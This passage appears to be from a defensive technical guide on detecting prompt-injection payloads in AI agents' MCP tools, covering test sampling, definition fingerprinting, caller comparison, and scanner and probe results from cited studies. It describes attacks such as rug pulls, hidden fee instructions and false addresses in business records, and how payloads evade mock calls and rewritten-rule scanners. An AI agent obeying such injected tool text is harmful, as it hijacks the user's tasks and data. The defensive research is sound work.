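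Testers may have to collect these figures themselves, because few developers publish them. When VentureBeat compared the documents for Anthropic's Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Google's Gemini 3 models and Meta's Llama in mid-2026, only Anthropic's showed how attack success rose with the number of attempts.

A long run of failed attacks covers only the kinds of attack that people tried. Willison (2026) discusses an AI assistant that withstood 6,000 attempts. By the rule of three, similar attacks would succeed less than about 0.05% of the time. Willison still advises against deploying a system where an injection could do irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attacker might get through.

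### When more calls do not help

The detection formula assumes that every response is equally likely to contain the payload, but many trigger conditions make this false. The next table compares three ways of making 150 test calls by the chance that at least one response contains the payload. It assumes that the server treats each session as a new client.

| When the payload appears | 75 sessions of 2 calls | 15 sessions of 10 calls | 1 session of 150 calls |
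|---|---|---|---|
| At random, in 2% of responses | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| In every response, in 2% of sessions | 78% | 26% | 2% |
| In every response after a client's third call | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| In every response, on 2% of days, with all testing on one day | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Only for an account that the tester doesn't use | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The three designs are equally good only if the payload appears at random on each call. If the server instead chooses whole sessions to attack, the tester should count sessions rather than calls, and a 95% chance of detection takes 149 separate sessions with at least one call in each. But one-call sessions will miss a payload triggered by a call counter like the one in Deadbugz, however many are run, so a test also needs some long sessions.

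For a date trigger, the tester should count days, not calls. If the payload is active on a random 2% of days, a tester would need to check on 149 days, about five months, to have a 95% chance of finding it, and extra calls on the same day would not help. Regularly spaced calls can do much better when the active period is continuous. If the payload appears for one fourteen-hour stretch each month, a tester who calls every twelve hours is certain to find it within the month, using about 60 calls. Because the stretch is two hours longer than the gap between calls, the tester can also vary the timing slightly to make the calls harder for the operator to recognise as a test.

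Unlike sessions and days, records are limited in number, so a tester can check them all. Suppose that one record in a database of 5,000 suppliers contains a payload and that each lookup returns three records. If each lookup picked its records at random, the tester would need about 4,992 calls for a 95% chance of seeing the payload. Going through the database in order takes 1,667 calls and is certain to find it. A tester with direct access to the database can skip the tool and export the text to inspect it.

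### A test procedure and its costs

It makes sense to try many conditions before repeating any of them. If the server always attacks one type of account, a single call from an account of that type will reveal the payload. The tester can make a few calls under each combination of client, account, query and time that seems worth checking, then use the remaining calls for repetition.

Before the first real call, the tester should check that the test can fail. Baig and colleagues found that an earlier version of one of their own security checks had a fixed result written into it, so it passed whatever the system did. A tester can have a colleague plant a harmless instruction in a few saved responses, then see whether the inspection finds it, which takes perhaps an hour. In the same team's tests, one agent also picked up another trial's session file, so a leak was logged under the wrong agent.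 Giving each trial its own files and credentials prevents this but takes some extra setup.

If a server injects only after a certain number of calls in a session, a test session must run past that number to detect it. The longest test sessions should therefore be at least as long as the longest sessions in real use. Long sessions are expensive to run through an agent because earlier tool outputs stay in the model's context. If outputs are about the same length and the model reprocesses all of them at every step, ten sessions of ten calls require it to process an output 550 times, while one session of 100 calls requires 5,050. Providers' discounts for repeated text reduce the difference in price. Running the normal client software with a simple script in place of the model is cheaper. The server still receives requests from a real client, but the script should copy the timing and arguments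 of real calls because the server could detect a difference.

In at least one long session, the tester should request the tool definitions and prompts again after every call and compare them with the originals. These requests need no model and cost almost nothing. However, a careful attacker could recognise a client that makes them unusually often, so other sessions should make them only as often as the normal client does. Restarting the server and reconnecting a few times takes some extra minutes and tests for payloads that wait for a second launch.

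Test calls should use the same client version, account type and outgoing network address as real users. This is the riskiest part of the procedure, because a hijacked agent with real access could do serious damage. The tester can reduce the risk by using an ordinary-looking account that holds invented data and by blocking any action that would leave the test environment. The company's account and network administrators may need days to set this up. Covering several types of caller also multiplies the number of calls. If the payload might appear for only one of six types, at random in 2% of that type's calls, a 95% chance of seeing it at least once requires 149 calls from each type, or 894 in all.

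**Varied arguments and dates.** The best test queries are a sample of what users have asked, since they retrieve each record about as often as users encounter it. The tester must remove any confidential information from these queries before sending them to an unapproved tool. If the server runs on its publisher's machines, the tester can vary the date only by waiting, which may delay approval by a month. If the server runs locally, the tester can change the clock in an isolated copy and try many dates in an afternoon, but this won't work if the server checks the time over the internet. If the tool places orders or sends messages, every test call will place a real order or send a real message unless the publisher offers a test mode, and the payload may be absent in test mode.

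For the supplier-lookup tool, a month's test might include two short sessions a day, twelve hours apart, with two calls in each and a rotating choice of accounts and queries. Ten longer sessions of thirty calls would cover counters and changing definitions. The total is 420 calls, which would take about three and a half hours to read. If every response is clean, the tester can rule out a random payload with an exposure rate above about 0.7%, as well as a call counter set below thirty. With only 70 sessions, the tester can rule out a payload that affects whole sessions only if it appears in more than about 4% of them. The test would miss a payload reserved for one customer's account.

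**Retesting after updates.** A clean result does not cover later versions, but testing each one takes many calls. A 95% chance of finding a payload that appears in 2% of responses requires 149 calls, so testing all sixteen versions of the fake Postmark package would have taken 2,384. Staying on one approved version and testing a new one only when there's a reason to adopt it takes far fewer. Users can't do this with a server that runs on its publisher's machines, but they can make a few calls every day as a continuing test. Five calls a day will reveal a payload that appears in every response on the day it starts, but will take a month to reach 149.

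Updating the agent's model can change the compliance rate, but it doesn't change the exposure rate unless the server chooses its targets by model. After an update, the tester can therefore replay a saved collection of payloads to the new model across a range of tasks instead of calling the tool again. Each replay requires one agent run, and the tester also needs to add new attacks to the collection so that it doesn't test only those that developers have already trained their models to resist.

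## Comparing a tool's answers over time and between callers

A test before approval covers a limited period and a few kinds of caller. Defenders can keep checking during normal use, without knowing what a payload looks like, by comparing two things that should match. For example, they can compare a tool's current definition with the one the user approved, this week's outputs with last month's, or the responses that two callers get to the same request.

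### Fingerprinting tool definitions

A tool's definition should stay the same until the operator releases a new version. A client can therefore detect any change with a fingerprint, a short code that a hash function such as SHA-256 calculates from the text. The same text always gives the same code, and changing a single character almost certainly gives a different one. The procedure has four steps:

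1. When the user first connects to a server, the client fetches its definitions and withholds them from the model while a person reads them.
2. If the person approves them, the client stores the full text and its fingerprint.
3. Each time the client fetches the definitions again, it recalculates the fingerprint before passing anything to the model.
4. If the fingerprint has changed, the client blocks the affected tool, shows a reviewer the old and new text side by side, and waits for a new approval.

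The fingerprint should cover everything the server sends apart from tool outputs, including the description of each argument, the server's general instructions and its prompts, since Deadbugz changed a prompt as well as the list of tools. Sorting the tools by name before computing the fingerprint avoids an alert when a server only changes their order. The client should leave invisible characters in, because an attacker may have used them to hide a payload.

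Trail of Bits' *We built the security layer MCP always needed* (2025) describes mcp-context-protector, a proxy between the client and the server that requires no changes to either. It blocks a new server until the user has reviewed its instructions, tool descriptions and parameters, then saves the approved configuration in a local database. After that, it blocks any tool that is new or whose description or parameters have changed, and it blocks the whole server if the server's instructions change. This also works for remote servers, which can change without the user seeing a new version number.

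The proxy also hides a blocked tool's text from the model. This matters as much as preventing calls because a tool's description can manipulate the model even if the tool is never called, as in the WhatsApp attack. *MCP Tools*, by Beretta, Carlock and Pease, gives the example of a daily-quotation tool whose description contains an instruction to add a hidden 0.5% fee to payments made through another tool.

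Approval also has to be complete before anything else happens. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) cites a flaw in Claude Code versions before 1.0.111, which could run a project's code before the user had accepted the project's trust dialog.

Human review of the changes is the weak point. Control codes can hide text on a terminal screen, so mcp-context-protector makes them visible during a review. The number of reviews is a harder problem. Trail of Bits warns that some vendors update their servers every time the underlying service changes, and that users who see too many alerts may miss a malicious change or turn the protection off. In such cases, it recommends that security engineers review changes centrally. If 200 employees all use the same ten servers and each server changes once a week, individual review takes 2,000 decisions a week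 and central review takes ten.

A matching fingerprint shows only that the definition is the one somebody approved. Fingerprinting can't detect a payload the reviewer missed, or a server that keeps its definitions but changes what its tools do.

### Notices of changed definitions

An MCP server can notify clients when its list of tools changes, but clients should not depend on this notice. The specification only recommends sending it, and a malicious operator can leave it out. *Compatibility at a Cost* (Yang, Bai and Lu, 2026) checked the ten official software kits for building MCP clients and servers against the specification and found that an honest developer could also leave it out by accident. In the Python kit, adding a tool did not call the function that sends the notice. The TypeScript kit did send it.

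The finding still holds in part. For version 2 of the Python kit as of August 2026, the example in Model Context Protocol's *Subscriptions* adds a tool and then sends the notice with a separate command, so a developer who forgets that command sends no notice. The TypeScript kit sends the notice automatically when a developer registers, updates or disables a tool, according to Model Context Protocol's *Notifications*. Model Context Protocol's *MCP Python SDK* lists a newer Python release, 2.3.0, dated 2 October 2026, so developers who rely on the notice should test it in their installed version.

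Even a notice that the server sends may have no effect. Model Context Protocol's *What's new in v2* explains that, under the July 2026 revision, a client has to open a stream and name the kinds of notice it wants. In *MCP*, a post on the forum of the code editor Cursor, a user reports that Cursor and Claude Code both ignored the notice during a session, so a newly added tool stayed unavailable until the session restarted. If the change were malicious, this would only delay the exposure until the next session.

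A client should therefore compare definitions at every refresh, with or without a notice. The July revision also lets a server set how long a client may reuse its list of tools. A separate monitor that fetches its own list may get a different version from the one in the agent's cache, so it is best to compare definitions at the point where the client passes them to the model.

### Comparing recent outputs with a baseline

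Fingerprints don't help much with most tool outputs, because outputs change for ordinary reasons. If the price of steel bolts rises by a penny, the supplier-lookup tool's output gets a new fingerprint, just as it would if someone had added a payload. Comparing the old and new fingerprints doesn't show how much of the text changed, or which part.

Fingerprints can help with the parts of an output that rarely change. A supplier's price and delivery time may vary daily, while the notes field stays the same for months. The client can store a fingerprint of each supplier's notes and send only new or altered notes for review. Fingerprints also save reading time during a test. If 149 responses contain only 40 different texts, the tester needs to read only those 40.

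For everything else, the defender needs a baseline, which is a description of the tool's normal outputs. It might record which fields appear, how long each one usually is, which web addresses occur, and whether the text ever addresses the reader or mentions other tools. A monitor can then look for outputs that don't match it. Someone should read the responses used to build the baseline, because if the tool was already returning a payload, the monitor will treat the payload as normal.

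*MCPShield* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a comparison of this kind as the last of three stages of defence. Before the agent uses a server, MCPShield makes trial calls to the server's tools. A language model invents arguments that fit each tool's definition and contain no user data, then checks whether each result contains instructions or conflicts with the tool's description. If the model flags more than half of the results, MCPShield rejects the server. Otherwise, the model reviews all the results together and makes a final decision.

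During real calls, MCPShield runs the server in a restricted environment and blocks access to any file or network address that isn't on a permitted list. It also records what the server does and has the model judge unclear cases. It is designed for servers that users run themselves, since a user can't observe or restrict code on someone else's machine.

By default, the periodic review uses the first five calls as a baseline, and the model compares recent activity with it after every three further calls. The comparison includes changed definitions, new network connections, file access and up to 800 characters of output, so it could miss a payload further down a long output. The model, which is told that change alone is not malicious, scores the drift from 1 to 5, with 4 as the threshold for rejecting the server.

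Zhou and colleagues tested this on 16 rug-pull patterns, in runs of up to 15 tool calls. In the pattern they describe, a weather server keeps its harmless definitions but switches to malicious tools at a random point between the fifth and fifteenth call. A definition fingerprint would not detect this. Without MCPShield, agents on six models resisted none of the patterns. The table gives the average share of attacks that MCPShield stopped, the stage that stopped them, and the share of harmless servers it wrongly flagged.

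| Model | Trial calls | Restricted execution | Periodic review | All stages | Harmless servers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 55.0% | 35.0% | 1.4% | 91.3% | 2.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14.6% | 54.2% | 26.7% | 95.5% | 3.2% |
| Kimi K2 | 2.4% | 58.3% | 17.9% | 78.5% | 3.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 33.8% | 46.3% | 17.5% | 97.5% | 18.8% |
| MiniMax M2.1 | 22.4% | 43.6% | 17.8% | 83.7% | 12.1% |
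| Qwen3-235B | 23.8% | 45.0% | 25.0% | 92.2% | 29.4% |

The stage figures don't always add up exactly to the totals that Zhou and colleagues report, but the differences are small.

Trial calls alone would have missed most of these attacks with five of the six models. This is unsurprising, because MCPShield made only two trial calls per tool in this test. A server with one tool would not reach even the earliest switch, though a server with three tools would receive six trial calls, which might be enough.

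Of the three stages, restricted execution stopped the most attacks with every model except GPT-4o-mini, but it would help much less against prompt injection. It detects what the server's code does, such as reading a private file or contacting an unexpected address, whereas a tool can inject a prompt just by returning text addressed to the agent. The other two stages together stopped between 20% and 56% of the rug pulls, depending on the model. That range may underestimate what they could do alone, because restricted execution stopped some servers before the periodic review could.

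False alarm rates vary even more than detection rates. DeepSeek V3.2 stopped the most attacks but flagged nearly a fifth of the harmless servers, while GPT-4o-mini stopped almost as many and flagged one in forty. Most of the false alarm rates are consistent with a sample of only 17 harmless servers, tested five times each, so they are rough. The choice of judge model clearly matters, and all six models date from 2025 or earlier, so anyone using a newer model would have to measure its rates.

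Another weakness of the trial calls is that MCPShield flags them as mock calls. A server that reads the flag can return clean responses until the real calls begin. One test server in a separate group of attacks behaved somewhat like this. It injected text into its outputs on every call, but touched files and made outside connections only during real calls. MCPShield stopped every attack in that group through either the trial calls or restricted execution. A server that also held back its injected text during mock calls would be harder to catch. The tester can leave out the flag, but a trial call to a tool that sends email may then send a real email.

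The trial calls used roughly 10 to 100 times as many tokens (the units of text that models process) as normal use of the server, which may limit how often a defender can repeat them. Each periodic review used far fewer, at 29% to 78% of normal token use on average.

### Payloads that come and go

The weather server stays malicious after it switches, so every later call is another chance to detect the change. A payload that appears at random in 2% of responses is much harder to detect by comparing responses over time. The chance that at least one of three recent calls contains it is 1 − 0.98³, or about 6%. Across all ten calls after MCPShield's baseline, the chance is about 18%.

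Collecting more responses helps only if the monitor examines them individually. Suppose one response in fifty has carried the payload since monitoring began. The 500 baseline responses and the next 500 each contain about ten payloads, so comparing the two groups shows no drift. Even if the payload first appears after the baseline, it barely changes an average. Adding 60 words to one response in fifty raises the average length by 1.2 words. A monitor is more likely to detect the payload if it compares each response with the normal range. If a supplier's notes have never exceeded 30 words, a single 90-word note stands out, however rare such notes are. An attacker can avoid this by writing a short payload in the style of an ordinary note.

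Grouping the responses can also make an intermittent payload easier to detect. If a payload appears for fourteen consecutive hours in a month, about 2% of that month's responses will look unusual, but grouping them by hour will show fourteen hours in a row in which every response does. Similarly, grouping by client isolates a payload that the server sends to only one customer, and grouping by the number of earlier calls isolates one triggered by a call counter. These groupings require no extra calls to the tool, but each one adds comparisons that could produce a false alarm.

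### Sending the same request as different callers

A payload sent only to certain callers may never cause a change in the tool's answers over time, because those callers have received it since their first request. The defender can look for it by sending the same request as different callers and comparing the responses.

The method comes from research on search-engine cloaking. Researchers fetch the same page several times as a search engine's crawler and several times as an ordinary browser, because many pages without cloaking also change between visits. They then check whether the two groups of copies differ from each other more than the copies within each group do.

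For an agent's tool, the procedure could be:

1. Choose a request that should give every caller the same answer, such as a search for one supplier's record.
2. Send it from a caller that closely resembles a real user and from the testing client, alternating between them within a few minutes.
3. Remove the parts that are expected to vary, such as times and request numbers, but keep the originals.
4. Measure how much each pair of responses differs, for instance by the share of sentences that appear in only one of them.
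5. Investigate if every difference between the two callers is larger than every difference within either caller's own responses.

With two responses each, *A*₁ and *A*₂ for one caller and *B*₁ and *B*₂ for the other, and *d* as the measured difference, the rule in the last step is

min *d*(*A*ᵢ, *B*ⱼ) > max(*d*(*A*₁, *A*₂), *d*(*B*₁, *B*₂)).

Two responses per caller are too few, because the rule can then raise a false alarm up to one time in three when the differences have nothing to do with the caller. Four responses can be split into two pairs in three ways, and at most one of those ways can satisfy the rule. With *n* responses per caller, the maximum false alarm rate is 2 divided by the number of ways to choose *n* items from 2*n*, which is 10% for three responses each, 2.9% for four and 0.8% for five.

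Those limits are valid only if ordinary variation affects both callers equally. If the tester finishes one caller's requests before starting the other's, a supplier who edits a record halfway through the test will appear to treat the two callers differently. Alternating requests between callers fixes this, because the edit will also show up as a difference among each caller's own responses.

Personalisation is a harder problem because the differences it produces are consistent. A supplier may always offer one customer a lower price, and a website may always choose its language by the visitor's location. Repeating the requests only confirms that the difference is real, so someone has to read the text that one caller received and the other did not. A different price or a translated menu is usually easy to explain, but a sentence with instructions for AI assistants is not. Matching the callers'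 location, language and account permissions beforehand leaves fewer differences to read. The tester should then vary those details separately, in case one of them triggers the injection.

Large harmless differences can also hide a small payload. If a page's advertisements change by 200 words on every visit, an extra sentence of 20 words will not satisfy the rule. In that case, comparing fields or paragraphs separately is better than comparing whole pages.

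If the rule finds a difference, a tester can identify the trigger by changing one detail of the caller at a time. It is best to start with the caller that resembles a real user. Suppose the server adds its payload only for a particular client program, on a paying account, outside a data centre. A tester who starts with a scanning client on a trial account in a data centre, and changes one detail at a time, will never meet all three conditions. Starting from the real user's profile, the tester receives the payload immediately and stops receiving it when any of the three conditions is no longer met. Changing the client's name is easy under the July 2026 revision of MCP, where client information is an optional part of each request. Setting up a second account or testing from an ordinary office network takes more work.

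Like other test calls, these comparisons are safest with tools that only retrieve information. The tool's operator might notice identical requests arriving from different accounts within minutes. Longer gaps make the test less conspicuous but give the data more time to change. An organisation with many users can avoid both problems by searching its logs for people who happened to make the same request.

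A tool's definition is easier to compare between callers than its outputs because it varies less. If 95 clients have one fingerprint for the definition and five have another, the five may have received a payload. They may also have different permissions or be the first to receive an update. Someone can check these explanations by reading the two versions. These comparisons won't reliably find a payload that appears at random in 2% of the responses to one type of caller. Finding it still takes about 149 calls as that type of caller.

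### Checking one response and using another

Comparing a tool's answers protects the agent only if the agent receives the text that the defender compared. A similar, long-known problem in programming is time-of-check to time-of-use, in which an attacker changes something, such as a file, after a program checks it but before the program uses it.

Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, studied AI agents that read something, such as a calendar, and later act as if it had not changed. They took 66 tasks from an existing benchmark, each requiring at least two tool calls, and judged by hand that 56 were potentially vulnerable to this problem. They then tested three defences.

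One defence rewrites the user's request to encourage safer plans, and it reduced vulnerable plans from 55 to 53. Another has GPT-4o read the tools' descriptions and label pairs of calls that could be unsafe in sequence, so that a monitor can stop the agent before the second call. This monitor detected up to 25% of the vulnerable cases in the benchmark's reference solutions, which is reported in the paper's summary as "detection accuracy". It detected 14% in the plans that the agent actually produced. The monitor was only slightly better than guessing at separating vulnerable cases from safe ones.

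The remaining defence combines two calls into one operation, so the model doesn't have to process the first result before the second call begins. With all three defences in place, combining the calls cut the average gap between them from 1.77 to 0.08 seconds. The share of completed runs with a vulnerability fell from 12% to 8%.

Lilienthal and Hong excluded the benchmark's prompt-injection tasks, so these figures don't measure how well the defences detect injections. A shorter gap between the two calls helps when someone else might change a file or a calendar in between. It does little against a tool whose operator decides separately for each response whether to add a payload, because two responses can differ even when they are very close together.

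Suppose a security program calls the supplier-lookup tool and lets the agent make the same call only if the response is clean. If the payload appears at random in 2% of responses, the program will receive a clean response and the agent a poisoned one 1.96% of the time (0.98 × 0.02). Without the check, the agent would receive a poisoned response 2% of the time, so the check barely reduces the risk. A server that recognises the security program could always send it a clean response, and then the check would not reduce the risk at all.

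Rashidi argues that stale checks and poisoned MCP tools are the same problem, because in both cases a system checks something once and then trusts it indefinitely. The survey suggests checking again immediately before use. If a tool can change its answer on every call, the response itself has to be checked. A proxy can hold each response, compare or scan it, and pass that same copy to the agent. This delays every call but doesn't require a second request.

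Web pages need the same treatment, since a page can change after an agent plans an action but before it acts. Rashidi cites a study that found this problem in ten open-source browser agents. The agent can read a saved copy that has passed the check, but it usually has to return to the live page to fill in a form or press a button. If the page has changed by then, the new text needs its own check before the model receives it.

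## Scanning each tool output for instructions

A proxy can hold each tool response and search it for planted instructions before the agent receives it. The search needs no history of clean responses, so it can catch a payload in a tool's first response, or a payload that the tool has always returned to everyone.

The scan has to finish before the model's next step, because the model can act on an injected instruction immediately. *Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think* (Zhu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks on agents running on nine open models in a simulated bank. Between 89% and 100% of the hijacked agents made the harmful call in their next step. Jia and colleagues saw slower compliance in a similar environment, but a defender can't rely on a delay.

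### How each kind of scanner decides

A pattern rule searches the tool output for a fixed phrase or format, such as a command to disregard earlier instructions or a string of hidden characters. The scanner flags the output if any rule matches. The check takes less than a millisecond and costs almost nothing, and a reviewer can see which rule matched. But a rule won't match the same request in different words.

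A text classifier is a small language model trained on labelled examples of injections and harmless text. It scores each tool output, and the scanner flags any output that scores above a threshold. The classifier takes less than a tenth of a second and can run on the defender's machine. It can recognise wording that isn't in any rule, but it works best on attacks that resemble its training examples.

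A model judge is a general-purpose language model prompted to decide whether the text contains an attack. The prompt can also include the user's task, so the judge can consider whether an instruction is related to that task. Each scan takes a few seconds and costs a fraction of a cent. Because the judge also reads the payload, an attacker can write text to mislead both the judge and the agent.

Known-answer detection checks whether a model still obeys a test instruction placed next to the suspicious text. *Prompt Injection Attack to Tool Selection in LLM Agents* (Shi, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tests a version in which the scanner tells a model to repeat a secret phrase once and ignore the text that follows, then adds the suspicious text. If the phrase is missing from the model's answer, the text has probably diverted the model, and the scanner flags it. This requires an extra model call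 for every tool output.

An activation probe reads the agent's internal activations instead of the text. At each layer, the model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, *h*. The probe multiplies these numbers by learned weights *w*, adds a constant *b*, and converts the result into a probability:

probability of exposure = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)), where *z* = *w*·*h* + *b*

Dong and colleagues take *h* from a single layer, after the model has read its whole context and before it writes anything. The calculation adds almost nothing to the cost of running the agent. However, the defender needs access to the activations, which providers of closed models don't normally offer. The defender may be able to get around this by running the same conversation through a small open model. A probe on Qwen3-8B detected injections in other models' recorded runs about as well as those models'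 own probes did. The defender then has to pay to run a second model over the whole conversation.

### How much the text scanners caught

*CAITLYN* (Liang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared several scanners on text alone, with no agent running. The paper's own scanner, also called CAITLYN, applies pattern rules first and sends any text that passes them to a language model in two parallel calls. The table gives the share of attacks that each scanner caught in four sets.

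| Scanner | AgentDojo | ASPI | SafeClawBench | AgentDefense | Time per scan | Fee per scan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 pattern rules | 0% | 0% | 0% | 8.8% | under 0.001 s | none |
| Trained classifier | 96.0% | 29.0% | 14.6% | 45.2% | 0.05–0.07 s | none |
| Model judge | 100% | 76.3% | 50.0% | 63.2% | 3.7–5.0 s | $0.0007–0.0008 |
| Model judge with four examples | 100% | 69.9% | 40.0% | 58.0% | 4.7–6.8 s | $0.0008–0.0010 |
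| CAITLYN | 100% | 76.3% | 63.7% | 76.4% | 2.1–2.5 s | $0.0003–0.0004 |

CAITLYN flagged 2.8% of a shared pool of harmless text, and the other scanners flagged none of it. Adding examples to the judge's prompt made the judge slower and less accurate.

Only AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, clearly tests the scanning of tool outputs, because its payloads arrive in data that tools return. SafeClawBench puts the attack in the user's own prompt, and ASPI puts it in the user's reply to a question from the agent. Liang and colleagues don't describe the makeup of the AgentDefense set. The judge's results of 50.0% and 63.2% therefore show that it can miss many attacks, but they don't show that it would miss half the payloads in tool outputs. The perfect score on AgentDojo may be too optimistic, because the benchmark has been public since 2024 and most of its payloads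 are undisguised commands.

Small differences in the table may not mean much. In a separate run, Liang and colleagues tested the parts of CAITLYN individually and then the full scanner again. The full scanner caught 82.1% of the SafeClawBench attacks instead of 63.7%, and 89.2% of the ASPI attacks instead of 76.3%. If the same scanner's recall can change by 18 points between runs, a ten-point lead in a single run is weak evidence that one scanner is better than another.

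False alarm rates can change even more when a scanner moves from a collection of text to a working agent. The trained classifier flagged nothing in the harmless pool. When Liang and colleagues installed it in five agents, it flagged none of AgentDojo's harmless cases in four of them but 57.7% in OpenCode, a coding agent. OpenCode was the only one that received the test data through MCP, so the format of real tool responses may have caused the false alarms. A defender should measure false alarms on saved responses from the tool itself, in the exact form the scanner will receive.

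Zhu and colleagues also used AgentDojo tasks, but found that scanning gave no protection. Their agent on Qwen-2.5-14B was hijacked in 97.4% of cases without a defence, 98.4% with a keyword filter and 100% with a model judge. In Liang and colleagues' tests, judges cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo to between 0% and 0.4%. The two teams used different models and attacks, and may have given their judges different prompts or handled the verdicts differently. A defender can't assume that a judge will help without testing the whole setup.

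At the prices in the table, a judge could scan all 10,000 of the supplier-lookup tool's monthly responses for $7 or $8. The delay of about four seconds per call is a bigger problem. Putting pattern rules in front of the judge, as CAITLYN does, hardly reduces the expense or the delay in normal use, because the rules save a model call only when they match an attack, and nearly all of the tool's responses are clean.

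### What activation probes detect

Dong and colleagues trained their probes to detect exposure to an injection, whether or not the agent obeyed it. Their data covered 92 combinations of task environment, attack and agent instructions. They trained the main probes on eight of these, and the strictest test used 16 others in which all three elements were new.

The probes scored at least 0.93 on that test, which means that a probe would rate a randomly chosen exposed case above a randomly chosen clean one at least 93% of the time. These scores are slightly inflated because the researchers used the same test to choose each model's best layer. They also don't measure how many payloads a probe would catch at an acceptable rate of false alarms. In the strict test data for one model, 24.5% of the cases were exposed, compared with 2% for the supplier-lookup tool.

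When Zhu and colleagues set their probes to flag 5% of normal runs, the probes caught between 86% and 100% of hijacked ones, depending on the model. They trained and tested the probes on runs from the same banking tasks, with an 80/20 split, so the results may not carry over to other tasks. The probes may also be detecting the presence of an injected payload rather than the hijack itself. Three of the nine models obeyed every injection, so their normal runs presumably contained no payload, and a probe could tell those runs from hijacked ones just by detecting the payload.

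Both studies found that a probe works better if it runs before the agent writes its tool call. On Qwen3-14B, Zhu and colleagues' probe caught 97% of hijacked cases when it ran as the model read the tool's result, but only 53% when it ran as the model made its next call. Dong and colleagues also found a weaker signal after the tool call.

A probe can trigger a milder response than blocking the tool output. Dong and colleagues inserted a short warning at the start of the agent's reasoning whenever the probe's score passed 0.5, and kept it there for the next three turns. On Qwen3-8B, this cut the attack success rate from 47.2% to 2.9%. When there was no attack, the agent completed 69.1% of its tasks with the defence and 65.6% without it. Inserting the warning at every turn stopped about as many attacks, but the agent completed only 54.3% of its tasks.

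To learn what the probes were detecting, Dong and colleagues asked each model two-option questions about its input and compared the answers with the probe's scores. For Qwen3-8B, the scores most closely matched the model's answers on whether a tool output contained a directive about how to respond. If that is the main signal, an installation guide full of legitimate directives might cause false alarms, and a false business record with no directive might go undetected. The published tests don't show whether either happens.

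### Payloads that read like ordinary business text

Tool outputs contain instructions for many legitimate reasons. A supplier's record might include an instruction for buyers to confirm large orders by email, and an installation guide consists mostly of commands to run. Whether such an instruction is an attack depends on who wrote it and whether the user would want the agent to follow it, and the scanner often can't determine either from the text.

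In *You Told Me to Do It*, Kao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this with README files, which explain how to install and use software. They took 500 from real projects and added instructions, worded to suit each document, to send a private file elsewhere. An agent running on Claude Sonnet 3.7 carried out the instructions in up to 85% of cases. They then tested several models as judges, along with scanners from LLM Guard, a toolkit from the security firm Protect AI. The table shows some of the results.

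| Scanner | Harmless files flagged | Files with a payload flagged | Files with a link to a payload flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM Guard, banned code | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| LLM Guard, banned words | 70% | 100% | 100% |
| LLM Guard, prompt injection | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| GPT-4o as judge | 0% | 90% | 30% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judge | 0% | 80% | 10% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judge | 0% | 30% | 0% |
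| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | 10% | 0% | 0% |

Two of the LLM Guard scanners flagged harmless and poisoned files equally often, so their alerts did not help identify the poisoned ones. The list of banned words included "test" and "private", which are common in software documentation. The judges raised few false alarms, but some missed most of the payloads.

Kao and colleagues acknowledge that the judges' results are a minimum, because the prompt only asked whether the file was safe and the models date from 2024 and 2025. The low figures for linked payloads can be improved by also scanning the linked document when the agent fetches it, since a judge that reads only the first file may see nothing but a link.

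People did no better. Kao and colleagues asked 15 volunteers to review three files each and make them clearer, and none of the volunteers identified a planted instruction as suspicious. This task is closer to how people normally read documentation than to a security review.

A payload that only states a false fact can be even harder to recognise. Liang and colleagues wrote 200 attacks in the form of vendor contacts, status fields, search results and similar records. In one, a file lists a genuine security contact, and a later status field gives an address that the attacker controls. Without a defence, between 76% and 78% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the agent. The standard defences, including pattern rules, a trained classifier and model judges, made practically no difference, as between 72.5% and 80% of the attacks succeeded against each of them.

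Shi and colleagues found the same weakness in known-answer detection in 2025. They wrote descriptions of malicious tools to persuade an agent to choose them over legitimate ones. Known-answer detection missed every malicious description, while raising almost no false alarms on thousands of harmless ones. The descriptions praised the tool and matched the user's task, so they contained no unrelated instruction that might keep the model from repeating the secret phrase. The test used only seven malicious descriptions for each combination of dataset and writing method, and these were tool definitions, not tool outputs. But the explanation applies to outputs too, because a supplier's note that gives a false address for orders would not stop a model from repeating the phrase.

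Shi and colleagues also tested scanners that measure how predictable the text is, on the theory that an injection makes it less predictable. The best of these scanners missed at least four of the seven descriptions in every combination, and it did worst on those a language model had written as normal sentences.

For the supplier-lookup tool, comparing a changed address with the buyer's own list of supplier contacts would be a more reliable check. This works only for facts the defender has recorded elsewhere, but it doesn't depend on the wording of the payload.

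### Attackers who adapt to the scanner

Most published recall figures come from attacks written without knowledge of the scanner. An adaptive attacker knows something about the scanner and rewrites the payload until it passes.

Liang and colleagues tested this on rules that CAITLYN had generated. When an attack gets through, CAITLYN can have a language model write new rules, which it keeps only if they catch the missed examples and flag few harmless ones. Most of the 77 runs failed, and only four rules survived the final checks. Those rules halved the success rate of the 200 business-record attacks to about 39%, although CAITLYN had used some of those attacks to write them. Three kinds of attack almost stopped working, while four others still succeeded at least 83% of the time.

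The researchers then gave another model the text of the four rules and asked it to rewrite 113 attacks that the rules had blocked. It had five attempts at each attack, with feedback after each attempt on whether the scanner had blocked it. It got 38 attacks (34%) past the scanner. Another 50 could not get through because the rules matched the attacker's address or other target, which the test didn't let the model change. The model succeeded with 60% of the remaining 63. A real attacker could often choose a new address, so 34% probably understates the risk. But the test didn't check whether an agent would still obey the rewritten attacks.

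Another round of rule-writing caught all 38 rewritten attacks but raised the false alarm rate from 0.4% to 2.0%. The attacker did not get another turn to evade the new rules. If each round of evasion requires broader rules, false alarms may keep increasing.

Dong and colleagues report much better results for probes, with scores of at least 0.956 against two adaptive attacks on two models. In one attack, a language model repeatedly rewrote the payload until the agent obeyed it, but didn't try to lower the probe's score. In the other, the payload included a single fixed sentence asking the model not to represent its awareness of the injection internally. The results show that a more persuasive payload can still be easy to detect, but not how a probe would perform against an attacker who can see its scores and rewrite the payload to lower them.

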